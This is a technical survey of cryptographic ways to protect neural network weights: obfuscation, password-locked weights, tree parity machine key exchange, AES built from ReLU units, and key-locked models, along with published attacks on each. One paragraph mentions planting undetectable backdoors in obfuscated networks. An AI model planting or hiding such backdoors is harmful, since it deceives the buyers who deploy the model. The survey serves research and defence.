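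This guarantee can be weak for a model owner. Suppose the company obfuscates a program that contains a secret seed, rebuilds the weights from it and answers questions. A plain program with the weights written into it computes the same function and reveals every weight. With enough padding, best-possible obfuscation guarantees only that the obfuscated program reveals no more than this plain one, though it may hide much more.

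### Construction from standard assumptions

For years, every proposed iO construction relied on a mathematical assumption invented for the purpose, and cryptographers broke several of them. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) gave the first construction that relies only on problems with a longer history. It needs four assumptions, all of which must hold even against attackers with a great deal of computing time.

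| Assumption | What should be infeasible |
|---|---|
| SXDH | In two linked algebraic groups, telling $g^{xy}$ from a random element when given $g^x$ and $g^y$ |
| Learning with errors (LWE) | Telling linear equations with a small error in each one from random numbers |
| Learning parity with noise (LPN), over large fields | The same, when most equations are exact but a few contain arbitrarily large errors |
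| Simple pseudorandom generators | Telling the output from random bits, although each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits |

Earlier research had reduced the problem to one missing component. It was a generator whose seed has a public and a private part, and whose output is a polynomial of degree two in the private part. Jain and colleagues begin with an ordinary generator and its seed $\sigma$, and publish the seed in masked form:

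$$b = sA + e + \sigma$$

Here $A$ is a public random matrix, $s$ is secret, and $e$ is an error that is zero in most positions. Under the LPN assumption, $b$ looks random to anyone without $s$. Subtracting $sA$ from $b$ gives the seed with a few wrong entries, so only a few of the generator's outputs are wrong. Jain and colleagues compute a short correction for those outputs in advance, include it in the private part, and arrange the calculation to have degree two.

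Cini, Lai and Woo (2025), in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE*, note that the versions of this construction built from well-founded assumptions are insecure against quantum computers. Researchers are looking for replacements based on lattice problems, the family that includes LWE. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) report that all current lattice-based candidates rely on new, non-standard assumptions, many of which others have broken.

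### What it costs to run

No one can yet obfuscate a useful neural network this way. In a 2017 test of an earlier type of construction, researchers obfuscated a program that checks whether 32 input bits are all 1. This took 23.5 minutes and produced an 11.6-gigabyte file, at 80 bits of security.

*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) removes a major source of delay from newer iO constructions. Most of these build on functional encryption, which lets the holder of a special key learn one chosen function of the encrypted data and nothing else. Turning functional encryption into iO used to require encrypting again for each bit of the input. *Diamond iO* replaces this repeated encryption with matrix multiplications, which by the paper's estimates makes the step at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster.

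In a June 2026 revision, Suegami and colleagues estimated that the improved step takes less than 10⁻³¹ per cent of the total running time. Even if that step were a single operation, the whole evaluation would need more than 10³³ operations, which would take a supercomputer performing 10¹⁸ operations per second over 30 million years. The scheme also relies on a new assumption about lattices.

The same team, Machina iO, is part of PSE, a research group at the Ethereum Foundation. Its roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, lists obfuscation at 64 bits or more among the aims for 2026. A 32-by-32-pixel colour picture, the kind used to test ResNet-20, contains 24,576 bits.

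Special hardware makes the problem much easier. *HardCODE* (Saha, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) keeps a secret key in a tamper-proof device and uses the internal structure of a block cipher to hide the circuit. The paper reports very small overheads for C-17, a standard test circuit with only six logic gates. ResNet-20 performs about 41 million multiplications per image, which alone would need more than 10 billion gates at 8-bit precision. The design also reintroduces a conventional key, and the protection ends if someone extracts it from the device.

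Work on obfuscating neural networks has so far been theoretical, and some of it concerns attacks by the model's supplier. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) cites a 2024 paper by Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues on planting undetectable backdoors in obfuscated networks. A backdoor is a hidden weakness that lets someone who knows the trigger change the model's answer. Obfuscation makes it harder for a buyer to check for a backdoor because it hides how the network works.

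### What queries reveal anyway

Even if obfuscation took less computation, it could not hide what an attacker can learn from a program's answers, because by definition the obfuscated program must give the same answers as the original.

Take a very small model with three weights and an offset:

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 + b$$

Consider a linear model with three weights and a bias $b$. Entering (0, 0, 0) gives $b$. Entering (1, 0, 0) gives $w_1 + b$, and two similar queries give the remaining weights. Four queries therefore recover the whole model, so even a perfect obfuscator could not keep the weights and bias secret from someone who can run it.

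Barak and colleagues point out that if an algorithm can learn a function exactly from queries, then the function is trivially obfuscatable. The owner runs the learning algorithm on the model and publishes the resulting program, which reveals nothing beyond what queries reveal because it was made from queries. The program conceals only the internal form of the original, such as the order of the neurons or a procedure the owner used to generate the weights.

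Large networks are harder to learn from queries, so a virtual black box would be an obstacle to an attacker, who would have only the network's answers to work from. Even then, the owner of a published file would be worse off than the owner of an online service, who can limit and log queries.

Attackers may not bother to learn the model, because they already have a working copy. An obfuscated program still runs for anyone who has the file, so obfuscation cannot make the file useless to outsiders. To do that, the program's outputs must be worthless without a secret.

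### Password checks and locked models

A password check is such a program, and cryptographers can obfuscate it with a proof of security. The check in the 2017 test is one example, although the only password it accepts, a row of 32 ones, is easy to guess. An efficient way to protect such a program uses a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length string that is hard to reverse. The owner picks a random value $r$, called a salt, and publishes it with the hash of the salt and the password $\alpha$. To check a password, the program hashes it with the same salt and compares the result with the published hash.

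The program can also release a secret when the password is right. Suppose that the secret is a file of model weights, $W$. The owner publishes three items:

$$r, \qquad h_1(r, \alpha), \qquad W \oplus h_2(r, \alpha)$$

The hash functions $h_1$ and $h_2$ are different, and $h_2$ produces as many bits as the file contains. The symbol $\oplus$ means that the owner flips each bit of the file whose corresponding hash bit is 1. A user who knows the password computes $h_2(r, \alpha)$ and flips the same bits back.

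The proof is short if the hash functions are treated as truly random. A simulator gives the attacker random strings in place of the last two items. The attacker can notice the substitution only by hashing the correct password, so the simulator tries each value the attacker hashes as a query to the password check. If one is correct, the simulator receives $W$ and can return hash values that fit it. Until then, the attacker has seen only random strings and so has learned nothing that password guesses would not reveal.

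The third published item is an encrypted file. The password determines a stream of bits that hides the weights, as in a standard stream cipher. A model released only on the right password therefore amounts to a model encrypted under that password. Its security comes entirely from the hash function and the password, so the same proof would hold for any other kind of file.

The proof assumes that the password is hard to guess, since an attacker can search for a weak password just as for a weak seed. It also assumes that the attacker has no other program containing the password. The program $C$ in the impossibility proof is a password check that releases a secret, and it is easy to protect on its own. It became vulnerable only because the attacker also had $D$, which contained the same secrets. An owner who builds the password into a second program, such as one that tests whether a customer's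 copy still unlocks correctly, can no longer rely on a proof that covers only the check.

A customer who enters the right password gets the full weights. The owner might prefer a program that checks the password and then answers questions without revealing the weights, but that would require obfuscating the model itself, which again faces the limits and computational overhead of general obfuscation.

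### Three games for published weights

Many schemes for releasing models aim for a middle ground between full encryption and open publication. Anyone can run the file, but with some handicap. Yang and colleagues proposed formal definitions for these schemes in 2025. They describe a scheme as five procedures, which train the model, run the original, generate any keys, produce the published version, and run that version. They define security through three games between the owner and an attacker.

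In the weight recovery game, the attacker has to reproduce the original weights, as Yang and colleagues did with TaylorMLP. They consider security in this game a weak goal. In an extreme case, a company could shuffle the neurons in each layer, adjust the connections to match and publish the result. The published network would give the same answers at the same speed, but an attacker would have almost no chance of guessing the original order. The scheme can therefore be secure in this game even though it gives away the entire model.

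The efficient inference game suits schemes that deliberately slow the published model down, as TaylorMLP does. The attacker receives the published model and an input, and must produce the same answer with less computation than running the published model normally takes. An attacker might win without recovering the original weights, for example by rounding the published weights to fewer digits.

Yang and colleagues prove that a scheme secure in this speed game is also secure against weight recovery, because anyone who can recover the original weights can run the fast original model on the input and win the game.

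The argument requires that recovering the weights and running the original model together take much less time than one run of the published model. Recovery from the largest model tested with TaylorMLP took almost ten minutes, which may well be longer than the published model takes to produce one short answer. Yang and colleagues conclude that TaylorMLP fails the speed game as well, but this follows more clearly if the attacker can spread the recovery time over many answers. A real attacker would do that, since one recovery is enough for unlimited use.

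The indistinguishability game borrows from the standard definition of secure encryption. The owner trains two models on the same data, with different resulting weights $W_0$ and $W_1$, and publishes a version of one of them. The attacker sees both original sets of weights and the published version, and has to say which original it came from. Yang and colleagues measure success as

$$\mathrm{Adv} = 2\left|\Pr[\text{correct}] - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

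which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for an attacker who is always right. Security in this game also implies security against weight recovery, because someone who can recover the weights only has to compare them with $W_0$ and $W_1$. The reverse does not hold. A scheme that publishes half the weights unchanged and encrypts the rest can prevent full recovery, but the readable half immediately shows which model it is.

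Any file that runs probably fails the indistinguishability game. Two models trained separately on the same data will disagree about some inputs. The attacker can run $W_0$ and $W_1$ to look for such an input, then run the published version on it and see which answer matches. Yang and colleagues limit the attacker's computation, and a limit below one run of the published model would exclude this attack, but anyone who downloads a model can do enough computation to run it.

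The definition of iO avoids the problem by comparing only programs that give the same answers. If the game added this condition, it would be a reasonable test of whether a published file hides the internal form of its weights, but it would no longer measure protection against people who only want to use the model.

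## Networks used to encrypt messages: tests and attacks

A network used as a cipher is meant to protect a message, usually from an eavesdropper, whereas obfuscation is meant to protect a model from the people who run it. Researchers have proposed such ciphers since 2002 and have been attacking them for almost as long.

### Two networks that agree on a key

In January 2002 the physicists Kanter, Kinzel and Kanter proposed using small neural networks, called tree parity machines, to let two parties agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper hears everything they send. Cryptographers already had ways to do this, the first published by Diffie and Hellman in 1976, but the established ones relied on problems in number theory.

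Each machine has $K$ hidden units, and each unit has its own $N$ inputs. The inputs are +1 or −1, and the weights are whole numbers from $-L$ to $L$. Unit $i$ multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the total, $\sigma_i$. The machine's output $\tau$ is the product of these signs:

$$\sigma_i = \mathrm{sgn}\Bigl(\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_{ij}x_{ij}\Bigr), \qquad \tau = \sigma_1\sigma_2\cdots\sigma_K$$

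The parties, A and B, start with random secret weights. At each step both machines receive the same public random inputs, and the parties tell each other only the value of $\tau$. If the two values differ, neither party changes anything. If they agree, each party updates the units whose own sign matches $\tau$:

$$w_{ij} \leftarrow g(w_{ij} + \tau x_{ij}) \quad \text{if } \sigma_i = \tau$$

The function $g$ resets any weight that passes $L$ or $-L$ to that limit. This update is called the Hebbian rule. Ruttor's *Neural Synchronization and Cryptography* (2006) also describes an anti-Hebbian rule, which moves the weights the opposite way, and a random-walk rule, which adds the input regardless of the output.

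The limits bring the two sets of weights together. Suppose $L$ is 3 and a certain weight is 1 for A and −1 for B. If both weights rise by one at each step, they become 2 and 0, then 3 and 1. A's weight cannot go higher, so the next values are 3 and 2, then 3 and 3. Once all the weights are equal they stay equal, and the parties can use them as a key. In Kinzel and Kanter's simulations in *Neural Cryptography*, the weights typically became equal after about 400 steps with $K=3$, $N=100$ and $L=3$.

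$N$ sets the number of weights, and so the length of the key, but has little effect on how long the parties take. $L$ affects both how long they take and the attacker's chance of success. $K$ determines how much the announced output $\tau$ hides about the hidden units. With three hidden units, four combinations of signs give the same $\tau$, so an eavesdropper does not know which units the parties have just updated. With one unit, $\tau$ reveals that unit's sign, and anyone who copies the updates ends up with the same weights.

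These weights make better keys than the weights of a trained model, because they start out random and the parties can generate new ones for every message. They also allow many possible keys, since 300 weights with seven possible values each give $7^{300}$ combinations, or about 842 bits. But an eavesdropper does not have to guess among them, because each step of the public exchange reveals information about the weights.

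### Why simple copying fails

An eavesdropper can run a third machine on the same public inputs and update it whenever A and B update theirs. Kinzel and Kanter report that this machine took, on average, about 1,000 times as many steps to synchronize as the parties' machines did, so A and B would have stopped communicating long before it matched theirs.

Klimov, Mityagin and Shamir, in *Analysis of Neural Cryptography*, published later in 2002, worked out the reason. Take machines with two hidden units, and let $p$ be the probability that a unit in one machine has the same sign as the matching unit in another. A and B update only when their outputs agree, which happens if both pairs of signs match or both differ. The probability that they then update the same units is

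$$\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}$$

For the eavesdropper the probability is only $p$, because A and B do not wait for her output to agree with theirs. When $p$ is 0.8, A and B make the same update 94% of the time, while the eavesdropper makes it 80% of the time. Wrong updates push the weights apart. In the simulations, the eavesdropper's machine tended to move closer to A's until about 80% of its signs matched, after which further copying tended to make the match worse.

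The designers also relied on a proof that nobody can determine a fixed machine's weights from too few of its outputs, and argued that weights that change should be even harder to determine. Klimov and colleagues objected that an attacker wants the final weights, which can be predictable even when nobody can work out the starting ones. In the example with a limit of 3, any starting value ends at 3 after enough upward steps.

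### Attacks with many networks

Klimov and colleagues then described three attacks and called the scheme "completely insecure". In the genetic attack, the eavesdropper starts with one machine. Each time A and B update their weights, she replaces every machine with four copies, one for each combination of signs that fits the announced output. When the population passes a limit, she deletes the machines whose output differs from A's and updates the rest. In tests with $K=3$, $N=101$, $L=3$ and a limit of 2,500 machines, at least one machine matched A's weights before A and B had fully matched each other more than half of the time.

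Unlike simple copying, the geometric attack uses the fact that if the eavesdropper's output differs from A's, at least one of her units has the wrong sign. In that case, she flips the sign of the unit whose total is closest to zero, since a small change in the weights could most easily have reversed that sign, and then updates her machine as usual. The third attack tracks the probability of each possible value of every weight.

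Kinzel and Kanter accepted that the best of these attacks finds the key when $L$ is 3. Their defence was to make $L$ larger. According to simulations by their group, the number of steps the parties need grows as $L^2$, while the success probability of the geometric attack falls exponentially:

$$t_{\text{sync}} \propto L^2, \qquad P_{\text{attack}} \propto e^{-yL}$$

Here $y$ is a constant that depends on the attack. Suppose, for illustration, that the attack succeeds half the time at $L=3$ and that each increase of one in $L$ halves its chance of success. To reduce that chance to $2^{-128}$, the parties would need $L=130$ and about 750,000 steps. Each party sends one bit per step, so each would still send less than 100 kilobytes.

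The same argument applies to ordinary key lengths, where a little more work for the users means much more work for the attacker. But the argument has to hold against the best attack, and the designers had measured only the attacks they knew about.

Shacham, Klein and colleagues, from their own group, described a better attack in *Cooperating Attackers in Neural Cryptography*. They ran 100 machines that all used the geometric attack. After about a third of the expected time, they began to find the most common combination of signs among the machines at every second step, and updated all the machines as if it were correct. This combination is right more often than a single machine's, just as the average of many rough measurements is usually better than one of them.

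This majority attack succeeded about half the time, and its success rate did not fall as $L$ increased. Shacham and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it found 98% of the weights. Under a different stopping rule, the rate was about 25%, which would still be disastrous for a cipher. They concluded that the system was insecure against this attack.

### What remains of the scaling argument

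The designers responded with Ruttor, Kinzel and Kanter's *Neural cryptography with queries*, in which A and B take turns choosing the inputs instead of using public random ones. Each picks inputs that bring each unit's total, divided by $\sqrt{N}$, close to a chosen value $H$ or $-H$. A small $H$ makes the signs harder to predict for anyone whose weights do not yet match. This hurts the eavesdropper more than the other party, because her weights are usually further from matching.

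With such inputs, the success of the majority attack again fell exponentially with $L$ in simulations, but the parties must choose $H$ from a narrow range. When $L$ is large, they can reach agreement only if $H$ is more than about $0.36L$. The success of a single machine using the geometric attack falls exponentially only if $H$ is below about $0.45L$. For 100 cooperating machines, the limit is about $0.38L$. An attack that lowered this limit by another $0.02L$ would leave the parties no safe value of $H$.

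Ruttor and colleagues acknowledged that the majority attack breaks the Hebbian rule with random inputs. They could not tell whether it also breaks the other two rules. *Genetic attack on neural cryptography* (2005) reports that the exponential fall also holds against the genetic attack. In his 2006 thesis, Ruttor states that the parties can reach "any desired level of security" by choosing suitable parameters.

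The thesis also explains that this is difficult to check because a simulated attack on a system strong enough to use never succeeds, so researchers have to measure weak systems and extrapolate. Klimov's team had shown that small values of $L$ are unsafe, and the designers' measurements suggest that some versions with a larger $L$ resist the known attacks. The majority attack had a different scaling law from earlier attacks, and neither result rules out another such attack. The thesis considers only attackers who listen. An attacker who can alter messages could pose as B to A and as A to B, unless the parties have another way to check each other's identity.

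Chakraborty, Dalal and colleagues (2015), in *Neural Synchronization based Secret Key Exchange over Public Channels*, say the inventors proved that following the weights is NP-hard. That would mean, roughly, that no known efficient method works in every case. It would not make a cipher secure, because a cipher has to be hard to break in almost every case, and the 2002 attacks succeeded on randomly chosen weights. The same survey describes a 2012 attack on permutation parity machines, a binary variant of the design, in which the attacker sampled possible weights and could find the key as quickly as the parties agreed on it.

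Researchers still study tree parity machines, for example in *Weight Equalization Algorithm for Tree Parity Machines* (2024), and *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Different Network Security Concepts* (2025) presents them as a method of key exchange. Tree parity machines were originally attractive partly because they did not depend on number theory. Anyone who wants to avoid the older number-theoretic problems can now use a lattice-based standard, which the US standards institute NIST published in 2024 after years of public attempts to break the candidates.

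### A hidden state that only one decoder can read

In a tree parity machine, the weights are random numbers that two parties have synchronized. In *Keys in the Weights*, Okatan, Akbaş and colleagues (2025) use the trained weights of a transformer as the private key. An encoder turns a message into a hidden state, a list of 256 numbers for each character. The sender transmits this hidden state openly, and the receiver recovers the message with the decoder trained alongside that encoder. Okatan and colleagues assume that everyone knows the architecture, the data and the training method.

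Small models were trained to copy strings of 8 to 30 random characters. The alphabet had 86 symbols, including three special markers, and the training set contained 6,000 strings. Three of the models differed only in their seeds (111, 222 and 333).

| Encoder's seed | Decoder | Strings recovered exactly | Characters correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Its own | 91.80% | 98.82% |
| 111 | Seed 222 | 0% | 1.03% |
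| 111 | Seed 333 | 0% | 0.98% |
| 111 | New model, also trained from seed 111 | 91.80% | 98.82% |

A decoder with a different seed did no better than chance, which is 1.16% for a guess among 86 symbols. Okatan and colleagues explain that training gives each model its own arbitrary arrangement of information in the hidden state. This did not require a deliberate secret in the models.

The result resembles the PRANC experiment, in which a slightly wrong seed produced a useless classifier. It shows that an unmodified decoder from another model fails, but an eavesdropper can modify hers. Even the intended receiver gets about one string in twelve wrong, and a 30-character message becomes about 33 kilobytes at 32 bits per number. The encoder also always produces the same hidden state for the same message, so an eavesdropper can see when a message repeats.

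### From the weights to the seed

The last row of the table matters most for the scheme's security. The model retrained from seed 111 matched the original bit for bit, so an attacker who knows the data and the training method can recreate the millions of weights from the seed alone, without stealing them.

Okatan and colleagues describe this control inconsistently. They write in their methods that they trained the second model on a different device, but in their results that it matched on "this hardware/software configuration". This matters a little because different computers can round the same calculation differently. If an exact match requires the same equipment, the attacker also has to guess which equipment was used, but there are few common configurations to try.

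To search for the seed, the attacker has to train a model for each candidate, but training took only eight passes through 6,000 short strings. If a run takes one minute, an attacker with one machine can try every seed from 0 to 999 in less than 17 hours. If the seed were a random 32-bit number, trying every candidate would take about 8,200 years on one machine, or about eight years on a thousand.

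The attacker can train candidate models before intercepting anything, and can reuse them against everyone who follows the same public recipe. She can recognise the right model even if the messages look random, by decoding the intercepted hidden state with a candidate model, encoding the result with the same model, and checking whether she gets the hidden state back.

A properly generated 128-bit seed would prevent such a search. But two parties who share one can also use it as an AES key, which would be faster and decrypt every message without errors.

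### Translating between models

A long seed does not protect against an attacker who learns to translate one model's hidden states into another's. Okatan and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which they call adapter alignment, and note that earlier researchers joined independently trained networks by training a small connector between them. Okatan and colleagues did not test such an attack on their own scheme.

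The simplest connector is a linear one. Suppose that the attacker knows the text of a few intercepted messages. She runs them through her own encoder, which gives her a pair of hidden states for each position $t$: $h_t$ from the sender's model and $h'_t$ from hers. She then looks for the matrix $M$ and offset $c$ that best turn one into the other:

$$\min_{M,\,c} \; \sum_t \left\| M h_t + c - h'_t \right\|^2$$

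Each of the 256 numbers in the translated state depends on 257 unknowns, so the attacker would need about 257 positions if the relation were exactly linear. The strings in the experiment average 21 positions, including the start and end markers, so 13 known messages would be enough. The true relation may be more complicated, and she would then need more messages or a more flexible connector. Once she had fitted the connector, she could feed translated hidden states to her own decoder.

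Okatan and colleagues assume that the attacker usually cannot obtain such pairs, because the sender runs the encoder privately, except when messages follow patterns. Many real messages do, because they begin with standard headers or greetings. Cryptographers expect a modern cipher to remain secure even if the attacker knows or can choose many of the messages.

An attacker might not need known messages. The encoder produces a separate list of numbers for each character. If the lists for the letter *e* resemble one another, an eavesdropper can sort them into groups and count how often each group appears. The scheme would then be little better than a letter-substitution cipher. The published tests do not cover this weakness.

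The paper recommends precautions that include limiting queries, adding noise, retraining regularly to change the key, and using a conventional signature or authentication code to detect tampering. It also states that the scheme, unlike RSA or AES, does not rest on a reduction to a known hard problem, but AES has no such reduction either. Cryptographers trust AES because specialists have tried to break it in public for more than 25 years without finding a practical attack on the full cipher. *Keys in the Weights* tests only a mismatched decoder.

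### AES built from neurons

A network can also carry out a trusted cipher. In the Eurocrypt paper *Deep Neural Cryptography*, Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) built AES from ReLU units. A ReLU, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(x, 0)$, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Such a network could decrypt its own input or check that a user has permission to run it.

To make a network that computes AES, the builders set its weights by hand rather than training it, and store a conventional AES key in it. All the secrecy is supposed to come from AES. In *Deep Neural Cryptography*, a talk about work he co-authored, Shamir says that every attempt to train a network to compute AES has failed, because a good cipher leaves no simple patterns in its examples.

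When the inputs are zeros and ones, the network gives the same outputs as AES. But it also accepts inputs such as 0.3 or −7, for which AES defines no output, and an attacker can use these to recover the key.

A tiny password check illustrates the danger. The unit

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - 1)$$

returns 1 for the password 101 and 0 for the other seven combinations of three bits. An attacker who may enter only bits has to guess. One who may enter any number starts with 0.5 in all three positions, which gives 0, and then adds 3 to one position at a time. The outputs are 2.5, 0 and 2.5. A positive output means that the password has a 1 in that position, so three queries reveal it. For a 128-bit password, Shamir's method needs 128 queries, while guessing with bits could take $2^{128}$.

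AES begins by combining each message bit with a key bit by XOR, which returns 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. One way to write XOR for a message bit $a$ and a key bit $b$ is

$$a + b - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$$

| Input $a$ | Result if the key bit is 0 | Result if the key bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 |

The attacker sees only the final encrypted output, not these results. But if the key bit is 1, the inputs 1 and −1 both give 0, so the rest of the network receives identical values and the two encrypted outputs are the same. If the key bit is 0, the rest of the network receives 1 in one case and −1 in the other, and the outputs will almost certainly differ. The attacker can therefore encrypt a block of 128 ones, then change one input at a time to −1 and see whether the output changes. Recovering the whole key takes 129 queries.

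Gerault and colleagues used a different formula, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$, which is the distance between $a$ and $b$. The attacker tries values slightly above and below 0 for an input, such as 0.1 and −0.1. If the key bit is 0, both values give 0.1, so the two encrypted outputs match. If the key bit is 1, they give 0.9 and 1.1, and the outputs usually differ. The demonstration program published with *Deep Neural Cryptography* recovered all 128 key bits from 512 pairs of queries. The paper reports a 100% success rate against full AES-128.

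### Restricting the inputs

Forcing every input into the range from 0 to 1 is not enough to fix the problem. AES next passes each group of eight bits through a fixed table called the S-box. The network computes each output bit of the table by adding up the outputs of 128 units, each of which responds only to inputs close to one particular pattern. When the S-box output is 00000000, none of the units respond, so a slight change to the inputs has no effect, but for any other output the change usually alters the encrypted result.

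Only the input 01010010 gives an S-box output of all zeros. The attacker tries different message values until the encrypted result stops changing in response to small changes. The message byte XORed with the key byte must then equal 01010010, so XORing the message byte with 01010010 gives the key byte. The key has 16 bytes with 256 possible values each, so trying every value for each byte takes 4,096 pairs of queries, the number the published program used to find the whole key.

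These attacks recover the first round key, which is the key material that AES applies first. This is the whole key in AES-128 but only half of it in AES-256. *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography* (Kim and Lee, 2026) recovers the second round key of an unprotected AES-256 network, which completes the key, in about $2^{39}$ (550 billion) queries. This would take a few days at the speeds measured for the AES-128 network.

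In an April preprint, *Assessing Geometric Security of AES Neural Realizations*, a different Kim (2026) reports recovering 1,000 random keys for each of the three key lengths without a failure. The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of rounds. But in September, Kim and Lee still wrote that known attacks recovered only the first round key. The two papers may make different assumptions about what the attacker can query.

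### A proof about exact numbers

Gerault and colleagues also designed a protected version that works for any cipher. It first rounds each input with a steep ramp:

$$\mathrm{STEP}(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(x - \tfrac{1}{3}\bigr) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(x - \tfrac{2}{3}\bigr)$$

This gives 0 for inputs up to one third and 1 for inputs from two thirds upwards. Inputs in between still produce fractions, because a ReLU network's output cannot jump from 0 to 1. The network therefore also computes a mask, which is 0 when all the inputs are bits and at least 1 when any input lies in the middle third. The mask lowers the outputs, and forces them all to 0 when it reaches 1.

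The security proof considers two cases. If any input lies in the middle third, the answer is all zeros, which reveals nothing about the key. Otherwise the ramp turns every input into 0 or 1, and the answer depends only on the ordinary AES output for those bits and on a mask that anyone can calculate. An attacker could therefore work out the answer from one ordinary query. Fractions and large numbers give her no advantage over bits, so breaking the protected network is as hard as breaking AES with chosen messages.

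In the published measurements, the protection added only 2.8% to the running time for a single 16-byte block and 0.3% for a batch of 10,000. Decrypting 10,000 blocks took 11 milliseconds, compared with 539 milliseconds for the run of the language model GPT-2 Large timed alongside it. Encryption reached about 46 megabytes per second, which is much slower than ordinary AES software but fast enough for many uses. The conference's reviewers of research software reproduced the paper's results.

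Shamir also suggests that the same protection would guard a network's other weights, since methods for extracting weights cannot tell key bits from anything else. The proof does not establish this, because it shows only that inputs other than zeros and ones reveal no more than zeros and ones do. Querying AES with zeros and ones is harmless because AES itself is strong, but the same queries may already reveal a great deal about an ordinary classifier.

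The proof also assumes that the attacker cannot read the network's weights. In the XOR formula, the key bit $b$ is one of the numbers stored in the model file, so anyone who downloads the file can read $b$ without sending any queries. This construction therefore does not help a company that wants to publish its model.

### The floating-point attack

The proof treats inputs as exact real numbers, but computers round them to a limited number of digits. In September 2026, Kim and Lee published an attack that exploits this difference to recover the first round key, and therefore the complete AES-128 key, from the protected version in 128 chosen queries.

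The attack uses an input value that the ramp fails to turn into a bit. For example, between about 8.4 million and 16.8 million, the common 32-bit format can store only whole numbers. For an input of 10,000,000, subtracting one third gives 9,999,999.67, which the computer rounds to 10,000,000. Subtracting two thirds gives 9,999,999.33, which it rounds to 9,999,999. The difference should be one third but is 1, so after multiplying by 3 the ramp returns 3 instead of 1. The AES part of the network then receives a number that is not a bit, which the protection was supposed to prevent.

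Using more digits does not prevent key recovery. For each of four number formats, from 16 to 64 bits, Kim and Lee found a suitable value and confirmed that the key could be recovered.

The attack shows that a network protected in this way can be insecure when it runs on a real computer. The proof still holds for exact arithmetic, and the attack does not reveal a weakness in AES. Kim and Lee block the attack by adding a clamp before the ramp, which keeps every finite input between 0 and 1 without changing the cipher or the original proof. A designer would still have to handle the special codes that computers use for infinity and undefined results. No one has yet proved that the complete network is secure with rounded numbers, so another rounding error could expose the key.

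A service that runs the network on its own computers can avoid this uncertainty with a few lines of ordinary code that reject any input that is not exactly 0 or 1. But a computer that can run such code can also run ordinary AES. Building the cipher from neurons makes most sense on chips that can run only neural networks, and those chips can't run the check.

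## Models that need a key to work: designers' tests and outside attacks

Some designers lock a model so that it is accurate only with a key, instead of encrypting the whole file. They often argue that standard encryption is too slow for so many weights and leaves the model unprotected in memory while it runs.

### How the locks work

HPNN, short for Hardware Protected Neural Network, puts the lock inside individual neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds an offset and passes the total through a ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero. The designers, Abhishek Chakraborty, Ankit Mondal and Ankur Srivastava, proposed in 2020 to give some of the neurons a key bit $K$ that can flip the sign of the total:

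$$z = (-1)^{K}\,(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \text{output} = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$$

If a neuron's key bit is 1, the sign of its total flips, so 2.5 becomes −2.5 and the neuron outputs 0. The owner chooses the key first and trains the network with these flips in place, so the weights suit only that key. The key is stored in a tamper-resistant part of the customer's device, and the weights can be public.

Alam and Mukhopadhyay (2020), in *Deep-Lock*, disguise every weight. A key schedule, which is a procedure for stretching one key into many, turns a master key into a separate key $k_i$ for each weight $w_i$. The owner combines the two by XOR and looks up the result in the S-box, the substitution table from AES:

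$$w_i' = S[\,w_i \oplus k_i\,]$$

The device reverses this for each query, so the complete unlocked model does not stay in memory between queries.

Other locks change only a few carefully chosen weights. *NNSplitter* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2023) altered 275 of the 11.17 million weights in an image classifier, and its accuracy on ten categories fell from 93.07% to 10%, the same as guessing. Altering the same number of randomly chosen weights left accuracy at 91.35%. NNSplitter finds which weights to alter by trial and error, using a controller that is rewarded when accuracy falls. It alters only weights that were originally close to one value (about −0.0012 in this model), so the secure hardware needs to store only their positions and that single value. The new values stay within the normal range so that they do not stand out.

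Wang and colleagues' scheme, ADALOC, removes much more, the 5% of neurons with the largest weights. The larger key makes updates easier, because the owner can adapt the model to a new task by training only the weights in the key and sending customers a new key instead of a new model. For ResNet-152, which has about 60 million weights, 5% is three million weights, or 12 megabytes at 32 bits each. That is more than the secure memory available to such applications, which is about 10 megabytes according to Zhou and colleagues.

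A lock can also act on the inputs. *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020) cuts each training picture into small blocks and shuffles the values in every block into the same secret order. The network learns to recognise shuffled pictures, so its users must shuffle theirs in the same way. *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key* adds two block-wise transformations. One inverts the brightness of values at secret positions, and the other encrypts values at such positions with a password.

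The key may also come from the machine itself. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit whose responses depend on tiny manufacturing differences, so no two copies respond alike. In *A PUF-Based Approach for Copy Protection of Intellectual Property* (posted in March 2026, after publication by Springer), Dorfmeister, Ferrarotti and colleagues XOR some of a model's weights with these responses. On a cloned machine the responses differ, so the weights come out wrong. The copied model still runs, but less accurately. Dorfmeister and colleagues chose this partly because a model that refuses to work would make the protection more obvious to an attacker. But they also assume that the attacker knows the method, and such an attacker will not mistake the less accurate model for an unprotected one.

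### The usual test

Designers usually measure a locked model's accuracy with the right key, with a wrong key or none, and after fine-tuning, in which an attacker trains the model further on a limited number of labelled examples. The table gives results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 training pictures.

| Lock | With the key | Without it | After fine-tuning |
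|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel shuffling in 4×4 blocks | 92.26% | 20.01% | 45.46%, with 1,000 pictures |
| All three block-wise transformations | 90.50% | 10.60% | 83.27%, with 10,000 pictures |
| Deep-Lock | Same as the unlocked model | About 10% | About 10%, with 5,000 pictures |
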